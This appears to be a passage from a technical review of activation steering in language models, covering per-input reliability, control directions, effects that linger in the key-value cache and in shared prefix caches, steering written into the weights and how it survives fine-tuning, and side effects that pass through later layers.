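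The result comes from few items and one family of models. The size of the benefit from subtracting the opposite is also uncertain, with 95% intervals from 0.05 to 0.44 on the smaller model and from 0.02 to 0.50 on the larger. The evidence for the reversal is stronger, because Jumle registered the prediction in advance and the effect of subtracting alternatives was larger, between −0.42 and −0.53, when judges from other model families scored the same replies. A faulty gate can't explain the reversal, because the gate left about 98% of unrelated replies unchanged.

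### Good on average, unreliable on single inputs

Jumle also tried to store facts in steering vectors. A vector made from "My dog's name is Pepper" mostly pushed the model towards the word "Pepper". At low strength the model usually said that it didn't know the name, and at higher strength it produced "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". At best, 15% of replies used a stored fact properly, compared with at least 96% when the fact was in the prompt. Jumle's explanation is that a model with the fact in its prompt uses attention to work out what each new question requires. A steering vector is an average over past inputs, so it keeps only what they had in common, and it stays the same for every new input.

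Behaviour vectors are also averages, and an average can be good even when many individual cases fail. Suppose steering raises the score for a behaviour by 3 on six inputs and lowers it by 2 on four others. The average change is (18 − 8)/10 = +1, the same as if the score had risen by 1 on every input.

Early papers mostly reported averages. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on individual inputs, using the method of Panickssery and colleagues on 40 datasets and two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they took the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer. A logit is the raw score that a model computes for a token before converting scores to probabilities. They measured this difference at seven steering strengths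 from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the results, and called its slope "steerability". A slope of 2 means that raising the strength by 1 adds 2 to the difference. A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

All the behaviours had inputs with negative slopes. On several datasets, these made up almost half of the inputs, even though the test questions came from the same source as the contrast set. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other, which suggests that how easy a dataset is to steer depends mostly on the behaviour and how the dataset presents it.

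Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to the answer format. They had balanced A with B and "Yes" with "No" in the examples, so these should have cancelled out of the vectors. Yet steering still worked better when the behaviour's answer was a particular letter or word. It worked better towards B on one corrigibility dataset and towards A on a dataset about self-awareness. So balancing the examples can remove a constant preference for B from the vector, but it can't ensure that the vector works equally well on every kind of question. Much of the variation on many datasets remained unexplained even after they accounted for the answer format.

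The vectors became somewhat less effective when Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They transferred best to the changed prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This is awkward for operators, who usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

### Agreement and separation

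Braun looked for an explanation in the activations at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 of the same datasets. Braun computed each vector from 250 pairs, tested it on 500 other questions, and measured how closely each dataset's individual activation differences aligned with their average. Datasets with closer alignment had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way.

Suppose that each activation has only two numbers, and that one contrast pair gives the difference (3, 4) and another gives (3, −4). Both differences have length 5. The steering vector is their average, (3, 0), which has length 3 and a cosine similarity of 3/5 = 0.6 with each difference. If the differences are instead (1.4, 4.8) and (1.4, −4.8), their lengths are still 5, but the average is only (1.4, 0) and the similarity falls to 0.28. Most of what distinguishes the behaviour in each pair has cancelled,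 and the steering vector contains only the small part that both pairs share. Steering may even move an input in the wrong direction if that input's own difference points away from the average.

The same cancellation makes the steering vector shorter than the individual differences. In the example, the differences are 5/3 ≈ 1.7 times as long as the vector when they agree more, and 5/1.4 ≈ 3.6 times as long when they agree less. In Braun's data, the ratio was around 2 for the datasets easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest. If all differences had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosine similarities of about 0.5 and below 0.25. So even for the behaviours that are easiest to steer, a typical pair's difference points well away from the steering vector.

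Braun's other predictor is how well the vector separates the two sides of the contrast set. It uses the amount of each activation along v, and compares the gap between the two averages, m₊ and m₋, with the spread within each side:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

where s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the two groups barely overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1, and many examples of the behaviour look like examples without it. Adding a fixed amount then leaves some activations short of the behaviour's range and pushes others past it. Datasets with a higher d′ were easier to steer and had fewer inputs that moved the wrong way.

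Braun repeated the analysis with directions from standard classification methods, and again saw clearer separation for steerable datasets. Even the datasets that were hard to steer separated almost completely along these directions. This is weak evidence that the model represents the behaviours cleanly, because the classifiers had 1,000 activations with 4,096 numbers each, and with so many dimensions a flat boundary can almost always separate that many points, whatever their labels.

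Braun compared seven ways of writing the contrast set, some with explicit instructions to show or avoid the behaviour and some with worked examples, and found none consistently better. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on this work, reports that steering moved between 29% and 43% of all inputs in the wrong direction, depending on how the researchers had written the examples. The share varied more with the behaviour, ranging from 3% to 50% on individual datasets.

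Vectors made for the same behaviour from differently written examples had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Some were nearly orthogonal but still steered about equally well on average, so it is hard to regard any one of them as the direction for that behaviour. Each probably captures part of the behaviour along with traces of how the operator wrote the examples.

The comparison also shows that closer agreement between activation differences does not always predict more reliable steering. Adding instructions made the differences agree so closely that ten pairs often gave a vector with a similarity above 0.95 to the one from 500 pairs, but steering did not become more reliable. This is probably because the encouraging and discouraging instructions add nearly the same difference to every pair, which raises agreement even if that difference has little to do with the behaviour.

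Braun concludes that a fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents in more complicated ways. The evidence is a correlation across datasets in one model, which poorly made datasets could also produce. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) extends the analysis to several model families and finds that simple measures of separation still correlate with steerability after controlling for major confounders. An operator can compute these measures from the contrast set alone, before steering.

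### Checking a vector against control directions

Any large enough change to a model's activations will alter its output, so a change in the target behaviour doesn't prove that the vector contains that behaviour. Researchers check this by steering with other directions that resemble the vector in some respect but shouldn't contain the behaviour. Raj used three kinds of direction, each of which rules out a different explanation.

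A random direction of the same length shows what a push of that size does regardless of where it points. A label-shuffled direction comes from applying the same procedure to the same examples after swapping the two sides of each pair with probability one half. If it worked as well as the real vector, the effect would have to come from something about the examples or the procedure other than the labels.

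The matched-divergence direction is a stricter control. Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. Raj therefore used KL divergence to measure how much the real vector changed next-token probabilities on 48 prompts about other behaviours. Raj then adjusted the strength of each random direction until its divergence on those prompts was within 10% of the real vector's, which worked in 94.7% of attempts. The control disturbs unrelated output about as much as the real vector does, so any remaining advantage of the real vector has to come from its direction.

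Raj compared the three controls with real vectors for the seven behaviours from Panickssery and colleagues. Raj used steering strengths that had kept losses on three ability tests within a set limit. Each of the 109 settings had 20 control directions of each kind. The table gives the average gain on the final test, where 0.1 means the probability of the behaviour's answer moved ten percentage points in the intended direction.

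| Model | Steering vector | Random | Label-shuffled | Matched-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.168 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.088 | −0.001 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.163 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.081 | 0.000 | −0.011 | 0.001 |

The real vectors averaged 0.124 and the controls averaged almost zero, so the direction matters. The averages understate the effect of the label-shuffled directions, though. The real vector beat the top 2.5% of random directions in 105 of the 109 settings, but it beat the top 2.5% of label-shuffled directions in only 79.

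The way Raj made the shuffled directions probably explains this. If three pairs all give the difference (2, 0, 0) and the sides of one pair are swapped, the average difference is about (0.67, 0, 0). Raj rescaled each shuffled direction to the length of the real vector, which here gives (2, 0, 0) again. Swapping two pairs instead would give (−2, 0, 0) after rescaling. Shuffled directions can therefore contain a good deal of the behaviour, but they point forwards about as often as backwards, so their average effect is close to zero even when individual ones are strong.

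A vector can pass all three tests and still contain a confound. The vector (2, 1, 0) from the earlier example would beat random, label-shuffled and matched-divergence directions on the target trait because it contains that trait, but these comparisons would not show that it also makes replies longer. An operator would have to measure reply length to detect this, which Raj's main test could not do because the model only chose between two given answers.

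## Is the change undone when the steering vector is removed?

Setting α to zero restores the original model exactly if the weights are frozen and the key-value cache is empty. The next-token probabilities for any text are the same as before, apart from rounding differences that can occur between any two runs. Replies may still vary in wording, as they do without steering.

Removing the steering vector does not always undo the change. In a running conversation, the cache still holds entries that the model computed under steering. Some operators also write the steering into the weights, or train the model while steering it.

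### What stays in the cache

Suppose that a model has 32 layers. An operator adds a vector after layer 16 to each of the 300 tokens in a reply and then sets α to zero. In layers 1 to 16, the cached keys and values are the same as an unsteered model would compute for that text, because the model computed them before the addition. In layers 17 to 32 they are different. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the key and value of a token with activation h as

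key = W_K h and value = W_V h

where W_K and W_V are weight matrices. This leaves out some details, such as the rescaling of activations before attention. At layer 17 the activation is h + αv, so the key gains an extra αW_K v and the value gains an extra αW_V v. In later layers the shift is less regular, because each layer's own output has also changed. Altogether, the cache differs in 16 layers for 300 tokens, which makes 4,800 altered pairs of keys and values.

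The operator doesn't steer token 301, but at layer 17 the model compares that token's query with the 300 altered keys and averages the altered values. For example, suppose token 301 attends to only two earlier tokens, one steered and one not. Without steering, each would get half of the attention, and if their values were 2 and 4, the result would be 3. If steering raises the steered token's similarity score by 1 and its value from 2 to 3, its share of the attention grows to e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73, and the result is 0.73 × 3 + 0.27 × 4 ≈ 3.27.

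Some of the steering therefore reaches token 301, although nothing was added to it directly. Its keys and values from layer 18 onwards reflect this, and the model stores them, so token 302 attends to them in turn. Correcting only the stored entries of the 300 steered tokens would leave the altered entries of later tokens in place.

Recomputing the cache from the first steered token onwards clears all the entries affected by steering, but the steered reply remains in the text, and the model continues from it.

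### Subtracting the vector one layer later

Adding αv after layer 16 and subtracting it after layer 17 doesn't fully undo the steering, because layer 17 has already computed with the steered activation, as in the earlier example of a layer that squares its input. The subtraction also doesn't change the keys and values that layer 17 has stored, which later tokens will attend to.

Steering the later tokens with −αv doesn't undo the change either. Token 301's activation at layer 16 was already normal, so adding −αv moves it away from normal, and the 300 altered sets of keys and values remain altered.

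### Separating the cache from the text

The steered text and the steered cache can both influence what the model does next. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, measured the two effects separately. To test whether language models act on internal states associated with good or bad feelings, they built a steering vector from passages describing states such as contentment and dread. They leave open whether the models experience anything, but their measurement of the cache doesn't depend on the answer.

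In each conversation, the model "visited" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each. On every visit it wrote a few sentences about being there. Berg and Kaiser steered the model only during visits to one zone. They then switched steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in. They measured preference as the log probability of the steered zone's name minus that of the other zone's name. A value of zero means no preference, and 1.1 means the model was about three times as likely to pick the steered zone as the other.

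They computed this score twice for the same text, once with the cache from the steered conversation and once with a cache recomputed without steering. In 300 conversations with OLMo-2-32B, an open model, the preference still followed the steering after the cache was recomputed. Positive steering had led to more cheerful descriptions, and the descriptions alone made the model prefer that zone. With the original cache, the preference generally rose more steeply with steering strength. Since the words were identical, the extra effect must have come from the cache. Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero.

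Steered text might still have affected the model's choice indirectly, for instance if the model favoured zones where the tone of the text matched the state in the cache. In a second experiment, Berg and Kaiser therefore had the model write all the descriptions without steering and applied the vector only while it processed them again to build the cache. The transcript then contained no sign of steering, but the effect on the model's choice was about as large as before. When they asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect changed sign in every model where they had detected it. The effect also remained when the visits contained only the zone's name and an empty reply.

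A model can repeat the conversation accurately and still show this kind of leftover effect. Berg and Kaiser asked the models to repeat, word for word, the first passage about a zone, and in most models accuracy stayed high as the steering got stronger. An operator who tested only recall might therefore conclude that nothing had changed.

The effect was robust in five of the seven models tested, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. In the OLMo family, it was small in the base model and grew mainly during direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Vectors for three neutral contrasts, such as indoors and outdoors, had smaller effects than the vector for good and bad feelings, so removing an ordinary style vector may leave a smaller effect than this result suggests.

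Berg and Kaiser cite two other findings that suggest the same thing. Sauers and colleagues found that brief steering can leave emotion-related traces in activations hundreds of tokens later. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that some models can identify a concept injected earlier in the conversation, and that this ability depends on access to the cache.

### How much later text changes

The evidence from ordinary text is more reassuring. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steered a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, to double-check less while solving mathematics problems. Vitenko added a vector as long as the activation itself, but only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times in one answer.

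To measure what remained in the cache, Vitenko ran 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice, once with the vector and once without. The tokens were the same in both runs, so only their probabilities could differ. Immediately after a steered paragraph break, where the vector acts directly, the probability of the next token changed by a median factor of 793. For all other tokens, which the vector could affect only through the cache, the median factor was 1.00, and 99.1% of the factors lay between 0.8 and 1.2.

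Vitenko's result probably differs from Berg and Kaiser's partly because Vitenko steered fewer tokens. Paragraph breaks make up about 3% to 5% of tokens in Vitenko's answers, while Berg and Kaiser steered entire passages. Berg and Kaiser also asked a question whose answer depended on those passages, whereas Vitenko averaged over every token of a mathematical text, many of which would be easy to predict with any cache. Even so, the remaining 0.9% amounts to about 22 tokens per answer, and a different choice at one of them could change the rest of the answer.

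Brief steering can have lasting effects on behaviour. Zhu and Zhu steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four, and then let the model continue without steering. Across four models and five tasks, this often had much of the effect of steering every token. In two of the tasks, the vector controlled how the model formatted its final answer, which came after unsteered reasoning.

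Zhu and Zhu suggest that the effect may persist through an altered internal state or through the generated text, which becomes context for later tokens. Their experiments can't distinguish between the two, but running the same text with a recomputed cache, as Berg and Kaiser did, would help. If the text is responsible, recomputing the cache will do little to restore the model's usual behaviour, and the operator will have to delete the steered tokens.

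Zhu and Zhu also prove that steering one existing token can have the same effect on a later token's attention as adding a word to the prompt. The proof covers one layer and holds the rest of the context fixed. This result helps explain why switching off the vector may be no more effective than telling a model to ignore an instruction it has already read.

### Long conversations and repeated steering

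When steering continues over many turns, each new token reads altered cache entries and receives the vector again. Vitenko cites work in which steering at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns. The content of the vector seems to matter too. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports that other steering methods drifted in 20-turn conversations, while its own method kept a combined score for fluency and expression of the target concept at 80%. That method filters out variation that the target concept shares with other concepts, so less unrelated material enters the cache.

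The choice of tokens also affects how much steering a model can take. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists the largest strengths that its experiments used with two models:

| Steered tokens | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All prompt and generated tokens | 3 | 3 |

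Steering the whole prompt alters all the prompt's cache entries from the steered layer onwards before generation begins, which may be why the limit is much lower. But the number of altered entries can't be the whole explanation, because steering every generated token also alters many entries, and its limit is the same as for steering a single token.

Another possible remedy is to intervene in attention directly, as Kang, Liu and colleagues propose in *Prompt-Activation Duality* (2026). Zhu and Zhu describe the method as following a prompt's contributions to attention.

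### Caches shared between conversations

A new conversation usually starts with an empty cache, but not always. Many requests to a chat service begin with the same system prompt, and recomputing its keys and values each time would be wasteful. *Fairway* (2026) describes how prefix caching lets one request reuse the entries that an earlier request computed for the same opening tokens. The serving program vLLM groups these entries into 16-token blocks and can reuse a block only when the text before it is also identical.

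According to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), vLLM identifies a cached block by a fingerprint computed from its tokens, the previous block's fingerprint, and optional extra information. Steering changes activations but not the prompt's tokens. If an operator steers the system prompt and supplies no extra information, an unsteered request with the same system prompt could therefore reuse the steered blocks. A steered request could also reuse unsteered blocks, which would make the steering weaker than intended.

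This is an inference from the matching rule, not a reported failure, and it applies only where the operator steers tokens that several requests share. The optional information can include the name of a LoRA adapter or a label chosen for each request, so a simple fix would be to use a different label for each steering setting, which would keep their cached blocks separate. Without such a label, a frequently used block can stay in the cache indefinitely.

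### Editing the cache on purpose

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, by Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), uses this persistence to make small models reason step by step. After the model processes the prompt, the operator adds one vector to the stored keys and another to the stored values at a single token position, in every layer. The model then generates the reply without further intervention. The vectors come from a contrast set in which one side includes worked examples with reasoning steps and the other gives only the final answers.

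Belitsky and colleagues argue that editing stored keys and values is more stable than activation steering. When an operator adds a vector at every step, its effects pass to higher layers and later tokens, where they combine with new additions. A stored key or value doesn't pass through any more layers, so an edit to it can't grow in the same way.

The argument is correct for the edited cache entries but doesn't cover the later tokens that attend to them. Those tokens have altered activations, and the model stores new keys and values computed from those activations, as in the 300-token example. With cache steering, the operator doesn't intervene again at each step, but the effect of the original edit still spreads through these new entries.

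The experimental support is also limited. Belitsky and colleagues varied the settings on one model, Llama 3.2 1B, and one set of science questions, ARC-Challenge. The model answered 53.7% of the questions correctly without steering and 55.0% with cache steering in the main experiment. As they varied the strength of the value edit from 1 to 10, accuracy peaked at 55.0% and fell below 52% at strengths above 8. Using three worked examples instead of one to build the vectors lowered accuracy from 55.8% to 52.4%. These drops are small, but they are larger than the 1.3-point gain from steering in the main experiment.

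In a test of five reasoning styles with an even smaller model, half of the replies in one style broke down into repeating the word "Strategy:" in a loop. Belitsky and colleagues suspect that the edit was too strong, since they had not tuned it for each style.

Belitsky and colleagues applied activation steering at every generated token but cache steering only once, so their comparison varied both what was edited and how often. Zhu and Zhu's results suggest that much of the advantage may come from steering only once, whether the operator edits an activation or the cache. Belitsky and colleagues tested single questions, so it is unclear how a cache edit behaves over a long conversation.

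A cache edit is easy to undo before the model generates anything, because the operator can subtract the same vectors from the same entries. Once the reply has begun, the keys and values of its tokens also depend on the edit, so the operator has to recompute them.

### When steering becomes part of the weights

An operator who wants steering to be permanent can store it in the model's biases. The last matrix in a layer outputs Wz + b, where z is its input and b is the bias. Replacing b with b + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is its strength, has the same effect as adding αv to every token's activation after that layer. A bias can't reproduce steering that a gate switches on only for some inputs, or steering that applies only to generated tokens.

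Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) state in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that a constant offset cannot be absorbed into weights, by which they mean weight matrices. The product Wz changes with z, so no change to W alone can add the same vector every time. A model without a suitable bias would need one added.

Projection does fit into a matrix. If a matrix contributes Wz to the residual stream, removing the direction d from that contribution gives

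Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

so the operator can replace W with W′ = W − ddᵀW in advance. As a small example, let W have the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), and let z = (5, 5), so that Wz = (10, 5). With d = (0.6, 0.8), the new matrix has the rows (0.16, 0.64) and (−0.12, −0.48), and W′z = (4, −3). This is the same result that projecting d out of (10, 5) gave earlier. To remove the direction from the whole residual stream, the operator has to edit every matrix that writes to it.

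After such an edit, there is no α to set to zero. Someone who downloads only the edited weights can't switch the steering off, and may not know it is there. The operator can undo the edit by reloading the original weights.

A smaller record may also be enough. For a stored bias, the operator needs only αv. For a projection, many original matrices give the same W′, so the operator must have kept dᵀW, which is one row of numbers per edited matrix. In the example this row is (1.4, 0.6), and adding d times the row to W′ restores W.

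Glass and colleagues also use amplification, which strengthens a direction that is already present:

W′ = W + a(ddᵀW)

This edit multiplies the activation's amount along d by 1 + a. With a = 0.5 and d = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (10, 5) becomes (13, 9), because its amount along d rises from 10 to 15. An activation with nothing along d stays the same, whereas adding a vector would move it. Anyone who knows a and d can reverse the edit by dividing the amount along d by 1 + a, apart from rounding errors in the stored weights.

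### Fine-tuning after the edit

Models often receive further training after release, which might weaken or erase steering stored in the weights. Glass and colleagues tested this on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In the main stylistic experiment, they amplified a direction for brevity, computed from prompts with and without an instruction to answer briefly. They chose the strength for each layer by searching over 200 trials for short replies with little change on unrelated prompts. Amplifying all layers equally with a = 1 had produced degenerate text.

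They then trained all the weights of the edited models in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 example answers from a general-purpose dataset. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) used a different dataset and a model that scored the replies, so differences between the two outcomes don't show which training method is harder on steering. To measure brevity, Glass and colleagues asked for very brief summaries in response to 300 prompts that would normally call for long explanations. The share of the effect that survived is

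P = (L_original − L_trained) / (L_original − L_edited)

where L is the average length in tokens. P is 1 if training leaves the shortening intact and 0 if replies return to their original length. Values above 1 mean that they became even shorter.

| Model | Original length | After edit | After supervised fine-tuning | Effect kept | Effect kept after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 100% | 95% |
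| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 118% | 109% |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 122% | 102% |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 29% | 113% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −3% | 96% |
| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 73% | 103% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models kept the whole effect or more, Qwen lost most of it, and SOLAR lost all of it, so the average of 73% doesn't describe any of the models well. Qwen's replies were already short, so its low percentage corresponds to an increase of only about 10 tokens.

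After RLHF, every model kept at least 95%. RLHF alone doesn't explain this, because models that went through it without the edit averaged 95.9 tokens, compared with 59.4 for the edited ones. Glass and colleagues report no such control for supervised fine-tuning, which may have shortened the Llama models' replies by itself.

In a second experiment on a safety-related behaviour, supervised fine-tuning reversed more of the change on average. Glass and colleagues link this to a small share of training examples that showed the original behaviour.

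### How behaviour returns while the edit remains

To test whether fine-tuning had simply undone the edit, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the edited matrices write along d, which is the length of the row dᵀW. Averaged over all 20 runs, covering both behaviours and both kinds of training, fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the edit's change to this length. No run exceeded 2%, even where the behaviour had returned completely, and the recovery of the weights did not correlate significantly with the recovery of the behaviour.

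Fine-tuning can restore the original behaviour by making later layers respond less to an edit, even if the edit itself stays intact. Suppose a reply is 140 − 4c tokens long, where c is the activation's component along the brevity direction. Originally c is 8 and the reply has 108 tokens. An edit that multiplies c by 2.5 raises it to 20 and shortens the reply to 60 tokens. If fine-tuning then adjusts later layers so that each unit of c removes only 1.6 tokens, the length returns to 108 tokens while c remains 20.

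Training can also change the edited matrices without reversing the edit. Suppose a matrix W has two inputs and the row dᵀW is (4, 0), so only the first input contributes to the amount along d. Amplification with a = 0.5 makes the row (6, 0). If fine-tuning then adds (−0.02, 0.3), the row becomes (5.98, 0.3), and its length moves only 0.6% of the way back to the original. But for a text with inputs 1 and −6, the amount along d falls from 6 to 5.98 − 1.8 = 4.18, close to the original 4. For a text with inputs 1 and 0, it falls only to 5.98.

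The measurements are consistent with this second route. Fine-tuning changed the weights about 2.9 times as much along d as along random directions. But in the six runs that allowed a direct comparison, the change was almost at right angles to the original pattern of weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.071. Glass and colleagues conclude that the model works around the edit, but they did not trace which parts of the network are responsible. They measured only the matrices that contained the edit, so they would have missed any changes in the matrices that produce queries, keys and values.

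Removing the edit after fine-tuning may therefore not restore the original behaviour. In the reply-length example, removing the amplification returns c to 8, but the later layers still subtract only 1.6 tokens per unit, so the reply grows to about 127 tokens instead of 108. Glass and colleagues recommend steering at run time where possible, because the operator can then compute a new vector for the fine-tuned model.

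## Why can a change at one layer affect unrelated behaviour?

Every layer after the steered one computes with the altered activation, so whether unrelated behaviour changes depends on how those layers process it. When the steering is weak, a short formula approximates the change.

### The first-order account

Suppose an operator steers behaviour i by adding αvᵢ to an activation h, where vᵢ is the steering vector. Some layers later the activation has become g, and the dot product uⱼᵀg measures how strongly g expresses another behaviour, j. The vector uⱼ is a readout, such as a linear probe trained to predict j from the activation.

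The layers in between compute g from h in a complicated way, but for a small enough change almost any smooth calculation acts like multiplication by a matrix. That matrix is the Jacobian, J. Its entry in row a and column b is the change in the a-th number of g per unit of change in the b-th number of h. Adding αvᵢ to h therefore changes g by about αJvᵢ, and it changes the measure of behaviour j by about

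α uⱼᵀJvᵢ

If j is the steered behaviour, this product is the effect the operator wanted. For any other j it is a side effect, and locality of behaviour requires it to be close to zero. Ong and colleagues scored 67 behaviours, so 66 products must all be small at once. The usual procedure doesn't ensure this. A contrast set determines vᵢ from examples of behaviour i alone, without using J or the other readouts. Steering at only one layer doesn't ensure it either, because the choice of layer only determines which later layers J describes.

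The formula splits into two parts because each layer adds its own output to the activation it receives. The Jacobian of one layer is I + C, where the identity matrix I passes the change along and C describes how the layer's output responds to it. With one layer between the steering and the readout, the side effect is about

α(uⱼᵀvᵢ + uⱼᵀCvᵢ)

The term uⱼᵀvᵢ is the overlap between the steering vector vᵢ and the readout uⱼ for the other behaviour. The term uⱼᵀCvᵢ is what the layer newly computes from the steered activation. Over several layers, J is the product of the layers' Jacobians.

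### Orthogonal vectors can still interact

Take two behaviours with steering vectors v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), and let the readouts u₁ and u₂ lie along the same two axes. The steering vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero. Let J have the rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1). With α = 1,

Jv₁ = (1, 0.5) and Jv₂ = (−0.5, 1)

Steering the first behaviour raises the second by 0.5, while steering the second lowers the first by 0.5. A cosine similarity of zero therefore doesn't rule out side effects. Nor can it show whether they are increases or decreases, because the cosine of v₁ and v₂ is the same in either order, while the two effects here have opposite signs. Ong and colleagues measured pairs of real behaviours that interact in this asymmetric way.

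Making the steering vectors orthogonal therefore doesn't eliminate interference. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) orthogonalises vectors before combining them and acknowledges that some interference remains. In the example, the vector that raises the first behaviour by 1 and leaves the second unchanged is (0.8, −0.4), since J turns it into (1, 0). This vector isn't orthogonal to v₂ because it needs a component against v₂ to cancel what the later layers would otherwise add to the second behaviour.

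### What later layers do to the shift

The formula ignores terms that, according to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, grow with the square of the change. The toy layer from earlier, which adds the square of its input to the running total, shows this growth. At an input of 2, the output is 6 and the slope is 5, so adding 0.1 to the input should raise the output by 0.5, but it rises by 0.51. Adding 1 should raise it by 5, but it rises by 6. Making the addition ten times as large increases the error a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1.

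Real layers may respond more predictably to steering. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, approximated each layer by its Jacobian and used these approximations to plan steering across layers. They found that the Jacobians of one layer at different activations were strongly correlated, so one matrix can approximate the layer for many inputs. Their method still measures the activation at each layer and adjusts the steering, partly to correct for errors in the approximation.

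The shift does not keep its direction, however. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors to improve performance at mathematics and measured the resulting shift across the layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One layer after the steering, each token's shift still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the average shift. The similarity then fell, though never below 0.3, and rose again near the output. The same vector therefore produces somewhat different changes in later layers for different tokens, so a side effect can appear on one prompt and not on another.

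A vector added at the last layer avoids this because no later layers transform it, but it can do less. In the Qwen model, the last-layer vector mainly made the reply more likely to begin with "To". Appending that word to the prompt without steering gave about three quarters of the accuracy gain.

Some of the change in direction may occur because layers routinely cancel part of each other's output. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, adjacent layers added partly opposing vectors to the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match, cancelling some directions almost completely and reinforcing a smaller set of others.

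Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why steering often needs large strengths. It could also worsen side effects. Suppose a steering vector contains 2 units of the target trait and 1 unit of a confound such as reply length. If the next layer cancels half of the trait and amplifies the confound by half, 1 unit of the trait and 1.5 of the confound remain. Doubling α restores the trait to 2 units but also raises the confound to 3.

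Steering can also disrupt effects that cancel out in ordinary text. *Parasite Features* (2026) points out that two directions may influence each other while the model offsets the influence in normal operation. Suppose that later layers compute a behaviour as b + 0.5a − 0.5c, and that a and c are always equal in ordinary text. Their effects cancel, so a appears unrelated to the behaviour. A vector that raises a by 1 and leaves c alone raises the behaviour by 0.5. This effect can't be seen in ordinary text, which is a problem for any method that estimates J from unsteered activations, as Ong and colleagues' does.

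### More features than dimensions

Even if later layers passed the vector along unchanged, the overlap uⱼᵀvᵢ would remain. It would be zero if all features (properties that the model represents as directions) were at right angles to each other. But a space with d dimensions has room for only d such directions, and a language model probably represents far more features than that. Researchers call this superposition, and it forces some directions to overlap.

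*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* illustrates the problem with three independent concepts in two dimensions. Their directions are 120 degrees apart when spaced as evenly as possible, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Moving an activation by 1 along any of them moves it by −0.5 along each of the other two.

In thousands of dimensions the overlap can be much smaller. Patrawala and colleagues note that the cosine similarity of two independent random directions in d dimensions has an average of 0 and a variance of 1/d. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so steering by 10 units would typically move the activation by about 0.16 along an unrelated direction. With 10,000 random features, the largest overlap would be around 0.06. The squared cosines of all these features sum to about 10,000/4,096 ≈ 2.4, compared with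 1 for the target direction, but this total is divided among so many features that no single behaviour would change much.

Learned features can overlap far more than random directions do. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) compared the vectors for five personality traits. Extraversion and openness had a cosine similarity of 0.68, and agreeableness and neuroticism had one of −0.55. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 0.68 would be more than 40 standard deviations above the average for random vectors. Only one of the ten pairs, conscientiousness and extraversion, was close to zero, at 0.04.

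One reason is that traits occur together in training text. *PERSONA* (2026) attributes the similarity between its vectors for "nervous" and "careless" to passages that describe anxious people as inattentive or clumsy. A model predicts such text better if one trait raises the probability of the other.

The contrast set can also make steering vectors overlap. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, some examples written to show only warmth or only sycophancy showed both, and hardly any were warm without being sycophantic. A confound shared by two contrast sets can have a similar effect. For example, if the positive examples are longer in both sets, the two vectors might be (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), where the axes are the first trait, reply length and the second trait. Their cosine similarity is 0.2, even though the traits have nothing in common.

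Removing the overlap between steering vectors can also remove part of the behaviour. When *Activation-Space Personality Steering* made all five vectors orthogonal, they steered much less effectively.

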